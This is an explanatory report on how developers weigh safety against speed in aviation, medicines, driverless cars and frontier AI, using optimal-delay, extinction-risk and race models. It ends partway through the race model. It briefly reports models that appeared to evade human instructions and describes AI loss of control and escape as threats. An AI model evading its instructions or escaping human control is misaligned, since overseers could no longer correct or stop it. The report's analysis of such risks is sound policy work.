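# Safety against speed in high-stakes technology, and who should set the acceptable level of risk

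## The question and its terms

Developers of aircraft, nuclear reactors, medicines and artificial intelligence (AI) systems must choose between releasing a product now and delaying it to make it safer. The choice depends on how much danger is acceptable, how long people should wait for the product, and who has the right to decide. Aviation, nuclear power and medicine have had decades to work out answers through regulators, engineering standards and, often, accidents. AI companies faced the question later, and some people in the field now want to adopt the answers those industries developed.

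Suppose an airliner is ready to sell, except that its engine anti-ice system can overheat. The manufacturer can ship the aircraft now with a warning to pilots, or spend another year on a redesign. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guideline for people who write safety standards, would rank the redesign first, because a safety feature built into the product is likely to keep working, while pilots may not follow a warning. But the redesign would cost the manufacturer a year of sales and leave airlines without the aircraft for that year.

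Boeing faced a version of this problem with the 737 MAX 7, its smallest MAX jet. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, approved the aircraft on August 3, 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it. According to ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight after years of delays* (2026), the FAA first required Boeing to redesign the engine anti-ice system to prevent overheating, update the flight-control software and improve the cockpit alerts. It is hard to tell how much of the wait was due to the anti-ice work, because the FAA also overhauled how it certifies Boeing's aircraft after two crashes of the larger MAX 8 killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The head of Boeing's commercial division also mentioned the pandemic.

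### Risk, and who bears it

In safety engineering, risk is the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from Guide 51. General business standards define risk more broadly, as any effect of uncertainty on an organisation's goals, including good effects. The narrow definition is more useful here because it keeps a product's benefits out of the estimate of its risk. The benefits are weighed later, when somebody decides whether the risk is worth taking.

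The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. If a product can fail in several ways, each with probability p and loss L, the expected harm is the sum of p × L over all of them. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of one death and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of a thousand deaths both come to 0.001 expected deaths a year, but few people would regard them as the same risk. The variance of the yearly toll, roughly p × L², is 0.001 for the small accident and about 1 for the catastrophe. The one-in-a-million figure is also much harder to trust, since it rests on few past events or none, and an error in it matters more. Some of the gravest harms feared from AI are of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues point out that nobody has relevant historical data on AI systems escaping human control.

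Engineers distinguish inherent risk, which exists before any safety measures, from residual risk, which remains after them. The public is exposed to the residual risk. A redesigned anti-ice system reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, and the same is true of any safeguard on an AI model.

A technology is safety-critical if its failure can kill or injure people, so its designers must put protecting life before their other goals. Reactors and airliners clearly qualify. Ziosi and colleagues also classify frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, as safety-critical. Most uses of a chatbot endanger nobody, so the case for this label rests on the few that could endanger people.

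Some of the harm from a failure, and some of the benefit from a success, falls on people who took no part in the decision, an effect economists call an externality. A company that bears the full loss from a year's delay but only part of the loss from an accident has a reason to wait less than everyone else would want. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, AI developers are in that position because they bear only some of the potential losses from the risks they create. Externalities can also make a company too slow. If a new medicine saves its buyers' families and employers a great deal of trouble, its maker collects little of that gain and so has too little reason to hurry.

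### Estimating a risk and accepting it

Arguments about safety often mix up three questions: how large a risk is, how much risk is acceptable, and who decides what is acceptable. Risk managers separate the first two, at least on paper. In the standard process that Ziosi and colleagues follow, *risk analysis* produces an estimate and *risk evaluation* compares it with criteria the organisation set beforehand. The developer can release the product if the risk falls within the criteria, and otherwise adds safety measures and repeats the analysis.

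Analysis is technical work. Nuclear engineers, for instance, use fault trees to trace an accident back to the component failures that could cause it, and event trees to follow an initial failure forward to its possible outcomes. Where records are thin, they may have to ask specialists for their best guesses. Suppose engineers using such methods estimate that the anti-ice system will wreck an engine once in ten million flight-hours, give or take a factor of ten.

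Whether the manufacturer should sell the aircraft depends on that figure, but also on what the flights are worth, what the redesign would cost, and whether to plan for the middle of the range or its bad end. Koessler and colleagues list nearly the same considerations for AI: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much to count the cost of safety measures, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They call these normative trade-offs, that is, choices about values, which better measurement would not eliminate. Acceptable risk is therefore best understood as the risk that comes with the option judged best, all things considered, and not as a property of the hazard.

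The separation is less clean in practice. Analysts make value choices when they pick which harms to count, and someone who controls the estimate can control the decision without arguing about what is acceptable. A fixed limit also gives a developer a motive to produce low estimates, a drawback that Koessler and colleagues concede even though they favour such limits.

A developer accepts some risk even if it doesn't name a figure. In one of Koessler and colleagues' examples, a company that releases an AI system might be accepting a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon with the system's help. Usually nobody has written such a figure down. AI companies tend to work with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability in a model at which the developer must add safeguards or stop. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) observes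 that each such threshold in one developer's published policy works as an implicit risk tolerance. It gives the policy 10% on whether it defines its tolerance even in words.

Fields differ sharply in who decides what risk is acceptable. In US aviation, the FAA rather than the manufacturer sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Frontier AI companies have largely set their own limits. The European Union's AI Act requires that the residual risk of the AI systems it classes as high-risk "is judged to be acceptable", but that phrase does not specify who judges. Koessler and colleagues think regulators are ultimately the most legitimate body to decide.

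### What each party gains and loses by speed

The developer's gain is the easiest to see. An early release brings revenue sooner and may win customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. Boeing's shares rose 6.7% on the day the FAA approved the MAX 7, according to Reuters' *US FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7 in win for planemaker* (2026). But an accident can harm the developer well beyond the product that failed. No MAX 7 had crashed, yet it went through a stricter certification process because of the MAX 8 crashes.

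Faster release gives users the product's benefits earlier, but they also carry much of the residual risk. Whether this is worthwhile for them depends a good deal on what they have now. A patient with a fatal disease and no treatment may reasonably want an unproven drug this year, while an airline passenger who can take an older, well-tested aircraft gives up little by waiting for a new one.

Bystanders have the weakest position because they bear risk without having bought anything, so they have no purchase to refuse. An engineering standard cited by Ziosi and colleagues lists pedestrians, taxi unions, parking enforcers and disability advocates among those a self-driving car affects. AI affects an even wider group. For example, an AI-assisted cyberattack can harm a hospital patient who has never used a chatbot. Bystanders may also gain when technology arrives sooner, if self-driving cars hit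 fewer pedestrians than human drivers do or if an AI system helps to find a cure.

A regulator has less to gain from haste. Officials who approve a dangerous product have to answer to identifiable victims, while people harmed by a slow approval often never learn that it harmed them. Speed also leaves officials less time to understand what they are approving, and they often already lack the information they need to make complicated trade-offs well, as Dario Amodei acknowledges in *Policy on the AI Exponential* while arguing for more regulation. Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

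Technical experts are harder to classify, because most work for one of the other parties. Speed cuts into their testing time, but release gives them evidence they cannot get in a laboratory. That evidence matters for AI, because tests before release do not reliably predict what a system will do in use. Outside experts are not always fully independent either. Ziosi and colleagues describe early AI audits in which the developer chose and paid the assessor, set the scope, and could in some cases veto the publication of bad results.

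### How a frontier AI model is made and released

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the overlapping stages of this work. Staff first collect and filter very large amounts of text, images and other data. In *pre-training*, computers run the model through billions or trillions of these examples and adjust the strengths of its internal connections, known as weights, until it has picked up general patterns. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In *post-training*, developers refine the model with selected examples and by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising those they do not. They alternate this with tests, including some for dangerous abilities. They then add software such as a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests,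 and deploy the result. The company often uses a new system internally before releasing it to customers. It can watch for abuse and change or withdraw the model if customers use it through the company's own service, but it cannot recall weights it has published for download.

A developer can therefore slow down at more than one point. Koessler and colleagues single out the decision to start a large training run and the decision to release a finished model. Anthropic slowed down at the first point in November 2026, when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

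The severe harms at issue are mainly misuse and loss of control. Misuse means that a person uses the model to do damage, such as breaking into computer networks or getting help with a biological weapon. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The evidence on misuse is more developed. Criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

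The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, though they were improving in relevant ones. Its evidence stops before December 2025, and that conclusion is quickly becoming outdated. Amodei has since written that serious risks from AI autonomy may not be far off, and Ortutay mentions recent examples of models that appeared to evade human instructions.

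### Three claims in dispute

The most familiar claim is that safety and speed trade off, so more of one means less of the other. Amodei treats this as a dilemma with every new technology, because regulation makes products less harmful but can also reduce their benefits and discourage innovation. That seems right as a general tendency, but it may not hold in a given case. Some safety work takes almost no time, and a hazard that a company leaves in can delay it longer than removing the hazard would have, as when the MAX crashes led to years of closer scrutiny. The terms of the trade-off can also change. In a later essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice. He argues that developers' choices can make the risks very small, though never precisely zero.

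The case for relying on experts is strongest when the task is to estimate a risk. People also often say that experts in each field should decide what level of risk is acceptable, with aeronautical engineers deciding for aircraft and AI researchers for AI, because outsiders can easily misjudge a hazard they do not understand. But knowing how often an engine fails does not obviously give an engineer more authority than a passenger over how many failures are worth a cheaper ticket, and defenders of expert judgement need some further reason to think that it does.

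The remaining claim concerns transfer, which means adopting in one field a safety practice or risk level developed in another. Amodei wants the United States to regulate frontier models as the FAA regulates aircraft, with compulsory technical testing and government power to block or reverse a release that falls short. He limits the comparison to the present stage, and allows that later systems may be less like airplanes and more like nuclear materials that someone could turn into a weapon. Even at the present stage, a safety practice may transfer more easily than a numerical limit. Testing by an outside body makes sense for a language model as well as for a jet. But the FAA states its limit on catastrophic failures per flight-hour, and it is unclear what the equivalent unit would be for a model that millions of people use at once for different things.

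## What haste costs and what delay costs

The claimed trade-off between safety and speed is easier to examine as a graph, with the length of the delay on the horizontal axis and the residual risk at release on the vertical axis. The line shows the lowest risk the developer could reach by each date with the people, money and methods it has. For most products it falls steeply at first, while engineers fix the obvious faults, and flattens as the remaining faults become harder to find. A developer on the line faces a real trade-off, because it can release sooner only by accepting more risk.

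Many developers could make a product safer without delaying it, or release it sooner without making it less safe. For example, two teams may run the same test because neither knows about the other, or a finished safety report may wait three months for a signature. Developers have to trade safety against speed only once they have cut this kind of waste. People who disagree about whether safety work slows a company down may be thinking of different companies, some with waste left to cut and some without. It is also hard for outsiders to tell which kind of company they are looking at. Companies tend to describe safety requirements they dislike as costly delays, while the regulators who wrote them tend to describe them as essential.

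Spending more money can speed up a technology without making it less safe, as it did for the Covid vaccines. A vaccine maker normally waits for good trial results before it builds a factory, since a factory for a failed vaccine is worth little. In 2020 several makers, many of them with government money, built production lines and filled vials while their large trials were still running. They also overlapped stages of testing that companies usually run one after another. The US Food and Drug Administration authorised the first of these vaccines for emergency use 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. That vaccine had still gone through a trial of more than 40,000 people. Had it failed, the makers and governments would have lost the money and thrown away the doses, but building the factory early would not have harmed any patients.

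Some of the time saved did come from collecting less safety information. The FDA asked for about two months of follow-up after the last dose in at least half of the trial's participants, so the trial could miss side effects that were very rare or slow to appear. Doctors found the rare blood clots and heart inflammation linked to some Covid vaccines only after millions of people had received them.

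### A model of delay

Suppose that each year of delay costs society an amount b, made up of the benefits people go without and the harms the product would have prevented. A disaster after release would cost L. If the developer releases today, the probability of disaster is p0, and safety work reduces that probability by a constant proportion each year, so that after t years it is p0·e^(-kt). The number k is the speed of safety progress. At k = 0.5, the probability falls by about 39% a year. The expected total cost of waiting t years is then

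C(t) = b·t + p0·e^(-kt)·L

The first term grows with delay and the second shrinks. Their sum is lowest at the moment when a little more delay costs exactly as much as it saves, which is when b = k·p0·e^(-kt)·L. Solving for t gives the best delay:

t* = ln(k·p0·L/b) / k

If k·p0·L/b is 1 or less, the best delay is zero.

Suppose a product has a 10% chance of disaster if released today, the risk falls exponentially with delay at a rate of k = 0.5 per year, and a disaster would cost as much as 100 years of delay (L = 100b, where b is the cost of one year). The best delay is ln(5)/0.5, or about 3.2 years, which lowers the risk at release to 2%. The expected cost is 5.2b, against 10b for releasing at once. The first year of waiting costs b and cuts the expected loss from disaster by 3.9b. A full fourth year would also cost b but cut that loss by only 0.9b, so the developer should stop early in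 that year. If a disaster were only as bad as 20 years of delay, the developer should release at once, with the full 10% risk.

| Starting risk p0 | Safety progress k | Loss L | Best delay | Risk at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 100b | 3.2 years | 2% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 100b | 4.6 years | 2% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 200b | 4.6 years | 1% |
| 10% | 1 | 100b | 2.3 years | 1% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 100b | 3.5 years | 5% |
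| 10% | 0.1 | 100b | none | 10% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 20b | none | 10% |

Whenever some delay is worthwhile, the risk that remains at the best moment is b/(kL). This formula doesn't include the starting risk, so a product that begins twice as dangerous needs a longer wait but should end up at the same 2%. That figure depends on what is lost by waiting, how bad the disaster would be and how fast safety work goes, and nobody chose it in advance as safe enough. This fits the definition of acceptable risk that the decision researcher Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues made familiar. A change in any of the three factors changes the acceptable level, even if the hazard itself stays the same.

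The best delay is longest when k, the rate of safety progress, is moderate. If progress is very fast, the work is soon finished, and if it is very slow, waiting reduces the risk too little to justify a long delay. If k = 0, each year of delay loses b and leaves the risk unchanged. The developer should then release immediately, or never release if the expected loss is greater than the product's total possible benefit. A pause during which nobody does useful safety work is a delay of this kind, however worried people are about the product.

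### What the model leaves out

Unlike the developer in the model, real developers don't know all the numbers. If a developer thinks k is equally likely to be 0.5 or zero, the best fixed delay drops from 3.2 years to 1.8. But instead of fixing a date, a developer this unsure would do better to wait a few months, see whether the tests are improving, and then decide whether to keep waiting.

Uncertainty about the size of the disaster, by contrast, favors a longer delay. If L is probably 20b but has a one-in-ten chance of being 2,000b, its average is 218b, and the best delay rises from zero to 4.8 years. A developer that plans for the most likely loss would release immediately, which would be a serious mistake in expectation.

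The model also leaves out who bears each cost. In the first example, L = 100b. If the company bears the whole cost of delay but only a fifth of the cost of a disaster, its own L is 20b, so it releases at once with a 10% risk, although society would be better off if it waited 3.2 years. If it also bore only a fifth of the cost of delay, it would choose the right date, because only the ratio of L to b matters. A race between developers lowers the company's ratio further, since a company that waits may lose its market to a rival.

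Perhaps the model's largest omission is learning from use. In the model, risk falls while the product is still in the laboratory, but some faults appear only in use. Waiting longer before release does little to reduce the risk from those faults. A small early release can reduce it much more, but only if the early failures are small enough to survive and correct.

### Two ways to be wrong about a drug

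A medicines regulator can approve a drug that does not work (a Type I error), which exposes patients to side effects without benefit, or withhold a drug that does work (a Type II error), which leaves them with the disease. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), a commentary critical of the FDA, describes the victims of the second error as lying in "an invisible graveyard".

In a typical trial, half the patients receive the new drug and half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. Statisticians turn the difference between the two groups into a score, and the drug passes if the score is above a critical value. By convention, they set that value so that a useless drug would pass by luck 2.5% of the time, and they make the trial large enough for an effective drug to pass about 80% of the time. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) calls these numbers somewhat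 arbitrary and traces them to manufacturing, where rejecting a good product by mistake does far less harm than denying a dying patient a drug that works.

For a trial of a given size, a regulator can reduce the chance of approving an ineffective drug only by increasing the chance of rejecting an effective one, and vice versa. A larger trial can reduce both but usually takes longer, so deciding how much error to accept is partly a choice about delay. If the chance of approving an effective drug stays at 80%, raising the accepted chance of approving an ineffective one from 2.5% to 25% cuts the number of patients required by about 70%.

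Montazerhodjat and Lo worked out which threshold would do the least harm. They estimated the harm to health from each error using data from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States. They assigned a probability, before the trial, that the drug works, and made the pessimistic assumption that a useless drug has side effects. They then searched for the combination of trial size and critical value with the lowest expected harm, counting both the patients in the trial and those who would take the drug afterwards.

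The best threshold depended heavily on the disease. The published version of *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) put it at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer, roughly ten times the standard 2.5%. Patients with late-stage pancreatic cancer rarely live five years, so trying a useless drug does them little harm compared with missing a good one. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, the best threshold was 1.2% to 1.5%, stricter than the standard. The 2015 version also gave figures for cirrhosis (16.6%) and for heart disease caused by high blood pressure (8.1%).

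These results support some of the criticism of the FDA, but not the general complaint that it is too cautious, because the same 2.5% threshold is too strict for one cancer and too lax for another. The agency has programmes that speed up the review of drugs for serious conditions, or that accept early signs of benefit in place of final outcomes, but Montazerhodjat and Lo found nothing in the published descriptions to suggest that the statistical threshold changes with the severity of the disease.

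The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures. The figures depend on average costs for a whole population, and two patients with the same cancer may feel very differently about a risky treatment. They also assume that the share of drugs that work is fixed. If the FDA approved a quarter of useless pancreatic cancer drugs, companies might test more drugs that are unlikely to work, which would raise the share of useless candidates and make the best threshold stricter. An ineffective drug on the market could also make it harder to recruit patients for a trial of a better one. Still, it is hard to think of an assumption that would make one threshold right for every disease. The approach is Bayesian, meaning that it combines the trial's data with what people had reason to believe beforehand. The FDA has recently issued draft guidance on using Bayesian methods in drug trials, and *Why and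 how to do Bayes for clinical trials* (2026) comments on that guidance.

### When to release a driverless car

Driverless cars are like a drug in that people are already dying without them, but unlike a drug, they improve with use. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, a US policy research organisation, compares the consequences of allowing the cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with those of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

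RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the study's 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. Buyers are wary, and the cars take 40 years to account for 80% of the miles Americans travel, but they improve with that driving and are about 90% safer by 2035. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other scenario, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are almost perfect. People adopt them faster, reaching 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 the cars have saved 580,000 lives. Early release saved more lives in the long run in every scenario the researchers tried, and in the short run in most of them.

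The result is this consistent largely because of the model's assumptions. The model assumes that the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day, so each mile they take over from a person saves lives on average, and that early release speeds up their improvement. Under these assumptions, waiting could help only through some side effect, such as faster adoption later. The model is useful mainly for showing how many lives could be lost by waiting. RAND explains that it does not forecast how quickly people will buy the cars or how quickly the cars will improve, because users supply those figures.

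Kalra is more cautious than her numbers. She warns that a public backlash after a crash, even one involving a fairly safe car, could stop the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thinks the right moment is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of a driverless-vehicle company at the time. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.)

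In practice, nobody can check beforehand whether a car meets a rule such as "release at 10% safer", because fatal crashes are rare per mile. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a developer would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate a car's reliability on deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or even hundreds of years. A regulator who insists on proof from test driving is in effect choosing a very long delay. The alternative is to rely on simulations, engineering arguments and a cautious first release.

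In practice the cars did not go on sale in 2020. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, instead opened its service in one city and added others over several years. By September 2026 its cars had driven over 271 million miles without a driver. The company calculated that they had been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, 2026, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*). The advantage was larger for pedestrians and cyclists, who never chose to take the risk. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) puts the overall reduction at 82%, which implies about 185 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,025. The company's figure for serious crashes is a 95% reduction (Carscoops, 2026, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved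 In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*).

Waymo has an interest in these numbers, so a July 2026 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, is a useful check. Over roughly 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, or 68% fewer, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The comparison is not perfect. In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) complained that information about driverless vehicles is much harder to sort through than ordinary crash data. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that the advantage did not hold up in the same way in Austin, Texas.

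Even so, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than human drivers in both a company study and an outside one, and the gap is too wide for small flaws in the methods to explain. The evidence on deaths is weaker. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so we would expect average drivers to have caused only about three deaths over Waymo's 271 million miles. That is too few for a confident comparison, as Kalra and Paddock's calculation suggests.

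Waymo's record is good evidence that a gradual release can work, but not that Kalra and Groves were right about a 10% margin, because its cars appear to be far more than 10% safer than human drivers. By expanding slowly, the company gained experience without exposing the whole country to its early mistakes. But slow expansion also meant that the cars replaced very little human driving in those years, so they saved few of the lives in RAND's first scenario.

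### Growth against extinction

Some of the disasters people fear from AI would leave nobody to correct the mistake, whereas a regulator can withdraw a bad drug and a company can take its cars off the road. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. His answer varies enormously with assumptions that look technical.

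In his simpler model, people can run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year raises consumption by 10%, about five times the usual growth rate of the US economy, and each year carries a fixed chance of ending humanity. There is no safety progress, so the only question is when to stop. The rule is to continue for as long as

(yearly extinction risk) × (value of a year of life) ≤ (yearly growth)

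where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. For an average American, Jones takes it to be about six, since economists commonly value a year of life at $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need of extra money.

If the extinction risk is 1% a year, people should run the AI until the value of a year of life has risen from six times consumption to ten. If the risk is 2%, they should never start, because the stopping point is five times consumption and the value is already six. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody can currently tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk.

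How long it takes to get from six to ten depends on how quickly extra wealth loses its value, which economists measure with γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, without limit. The best plan is then to run the AI for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling however rich people become, and the best plan is to stop after 4.5 years, with a total risk of 4%. At γ = 3, it is to stop after 2.4 years, with a total risk of 2%.

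In Jones's second model, adopting the AI carries a one-off chance that everybody dies, and brings benefits afterwards if they survive. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking. In the columns headed "longer lives", AI also halves the death rate, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
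|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2 or 3, which Jones finds more plausible, going from fast growth to infinite wealth hardly changes the acceptable risk, while longer lives raise it several times over. This is because extra money is worth less to people the more they have, whereas extra years of life are, in Jones's words, "in the same units" as the risk of dying. The case for accepting the risk of AI therefore depends much more on medicine than on prosperity, and a forecast of rapid growth alone would justify only a small risk.

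Jones admits that his model leaves out safety work and the option of delaying until the risk is lower. He later wrote a paper on how much society should spend on reducing the risk, which he lists in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025). Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added a pause to the original model and then found a mistake in the code. In the corrected version, it is sometimes best to pause first. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people would disagree and want lower limits than those in his table.

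### The timing of superintelligence

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is mainly about delay. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to make human extinction a subject of academic study, uses "superintelligence" to mean AI far more capable than people. He considers only the interests of people who are already alive, an approach philosophers call person-affecting.

Bostrom starts by observing that everyone alive will die without some drastic advance in medicine. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence, if it went well, would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, giving them about 1,400 more years. If the only options were to launch at once or never,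 launching would raise life expectancy so long as the chance of killing everyone was below 97%, since 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. This limit depends heavily on the medical assumption, and would fall to 33% if success gave people only 20 extra years.

When delay is possible, Bostrom's formula has the same form as the model above. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m1 the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the speed of safety progress. The best delay is

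t* = ln(p0·(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)) / r

and the risk that remains at launch is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, the remaining risk is about 19%. A project that began with a 20% chance of killing everyone should wait eight months, one that began at 50% should wait 9.4 years, and one that began at 5% should not wait. If safety work cuts the risk by half each year, the remaining risk is about 3%.

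A 19% chance of killing everyone sounds absurdly high. It comes from the large loss this model assigns to each year of delay, in which one person in 40 dies who might otherwise have lived for many centuries. In the earlier model's notation, the loss of every living person is only about 41 times as bad as a year's wait.

Bostrom tests several variations of his model, including a case where the starting risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by only 1% a year. In the basic model, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people discount future years at 3% a year, the best delay becomes 29 years. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good as life now, the best delay returns to zero. If each extra year of life is worth slightly less than the one before, it is 4.4 years. The model gives almost no guidance in a case like this because the answer changes so much with the assumptions,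 though Bostrom is right that long delays are uncommon across his tables as a whole.

His more practical suggestion is that any pause should come just after developers build a dangerous system and before they release it widely. He expects safety progress to be fastest then, because researchers can learn more about a system once they have it in front of them. A pause of some months or a few years at that stage could be worth more than a longer one earlier. He summarises this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan changes from a fixed date to a rule, which is to launch soon if the tests go well and keep working if they do not. This rule is a better guide than any of the tables, but it requires tests that can detect the danger and people who will act on a bad result.

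Bostrom does not present the paper as a policy recommendation. He lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as by moving the work to secret military programmes or by becoming permanent. He also notes that the old and the sick should generally want an earlier launch than the young and healthy, who can wait longer for better odds. If ordinary medicine found a way to slow ageing, far fewer people would die during a delay, and waiting as long as 50 years could make sense.

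### Counting future people

The main objection to Bostrom's argument is that his calculation gives no weight to the future people who would never live if humanity went extinct. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom finds this omission especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade people that future generations matter so much. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader pointed out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's future on slim chances of immortality. Replying to another reader's criticism there, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He thinks it may be part of a more complicated view, and is worth analysing for that reason.

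Haggstrom also doubts that living people want what the model assumes. He suspects most people would refuse a thousand-year life if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, and many care about what happens after their death. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a gamble. Whether or not he is right about consent, his point about preferences weakens the calculation even by its own standard, because a person who cares about future generations loses more from extinction than the remaining years of their own life.

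Counting future people makes the best delay longer. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, and that each of those years matters equally. Extinction is then about 10,000 times as bad as a year's delay, instead of 41 times. With a starting risk of 10% and k = 0.5, the best delay in the earlier model rises to 12 years, and the remaining risk falls to 0.02%. If safety progress is slow, at k = 0.01, the best delay is 230 years. People who give future people full weight will therefore disagree about timing mostly because they disagree about how fast safety research can go.

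One of Jones's results seems to favor speed. If AI brings only wealth, giving the future more weight lowers the acceptable risk, from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2 and infinite wealth. If AI also halves the death rate, giving the future more weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations would enjoy the longer lives too. But this result assumes a choice between adopting AI now and never adopting it. If people can wait, later generations can still have the longer lives. A ten-year delay would forgo about 0.1% of the benefit over a 10,000-year future, so it would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by much more than 0.1 percentage points.

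Concern for future people does not justify waiting until AI carries no risk, because a nuclear war, an engineered plague or another threat could wipe out humanity in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs that danger against the danger from AI. In one example, other threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, advanced AI would remove them, and safety work cuts the AI risk by about a tenth each year. Humanity's chance of survival is then highest if developers launch when the AI risk has fallen to about 1%. Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept a risk of a few percent. He adds that people who care only about their own survival should be willing to accept even larger risks.

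## How competition and deadlines change the choice

So far, this report has considered a single developer choosing when to release. A rival increases the company's loss from a year's delay, but it doesn't increase society's loss by as much. Most of what the company would lose is business that goes to the rival, whose customers still get a product.

Even a monopolist may take too much risk, because outsiders bear part of the harm. Competition can also push companies into taking more risk than they want. Suppose two companies would each spend another six months on testing if the other did the same. If the first to market takes most of the customers, both will release early for fear of losing them to the other. Both would be better off under a rule that made them wait.

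### A model of a race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*. They had AI in mind, but the model could describe any race in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a random ability c between 0 and a maximum μ. It then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and ends in disaster with probability 1 − s, regardless of the losers' safety levels.

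A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) are racing with μ = 1, and neither knows its own ability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each wins half the time and no win ends in disaster, so each team's expected value is 0.5. If one team cuts its safety to 0.9, it wins about 60% of the time and its expected value rises to about 0.54 (0.595 × 0.9). The other team follows. With both at 0.9, each wins half the time again and has an expected value of only 0.45, but either could still gain by cutting further. The cuts continue until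 both reach 0.5, where the added risk of disaster from another cut would outweigh the better chance of winning. The race now has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and each team's expected value is 0.25, half of what it was at the start.

With n teams, a small cut of ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s·e more to the team than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at

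s = μ/(e·n)

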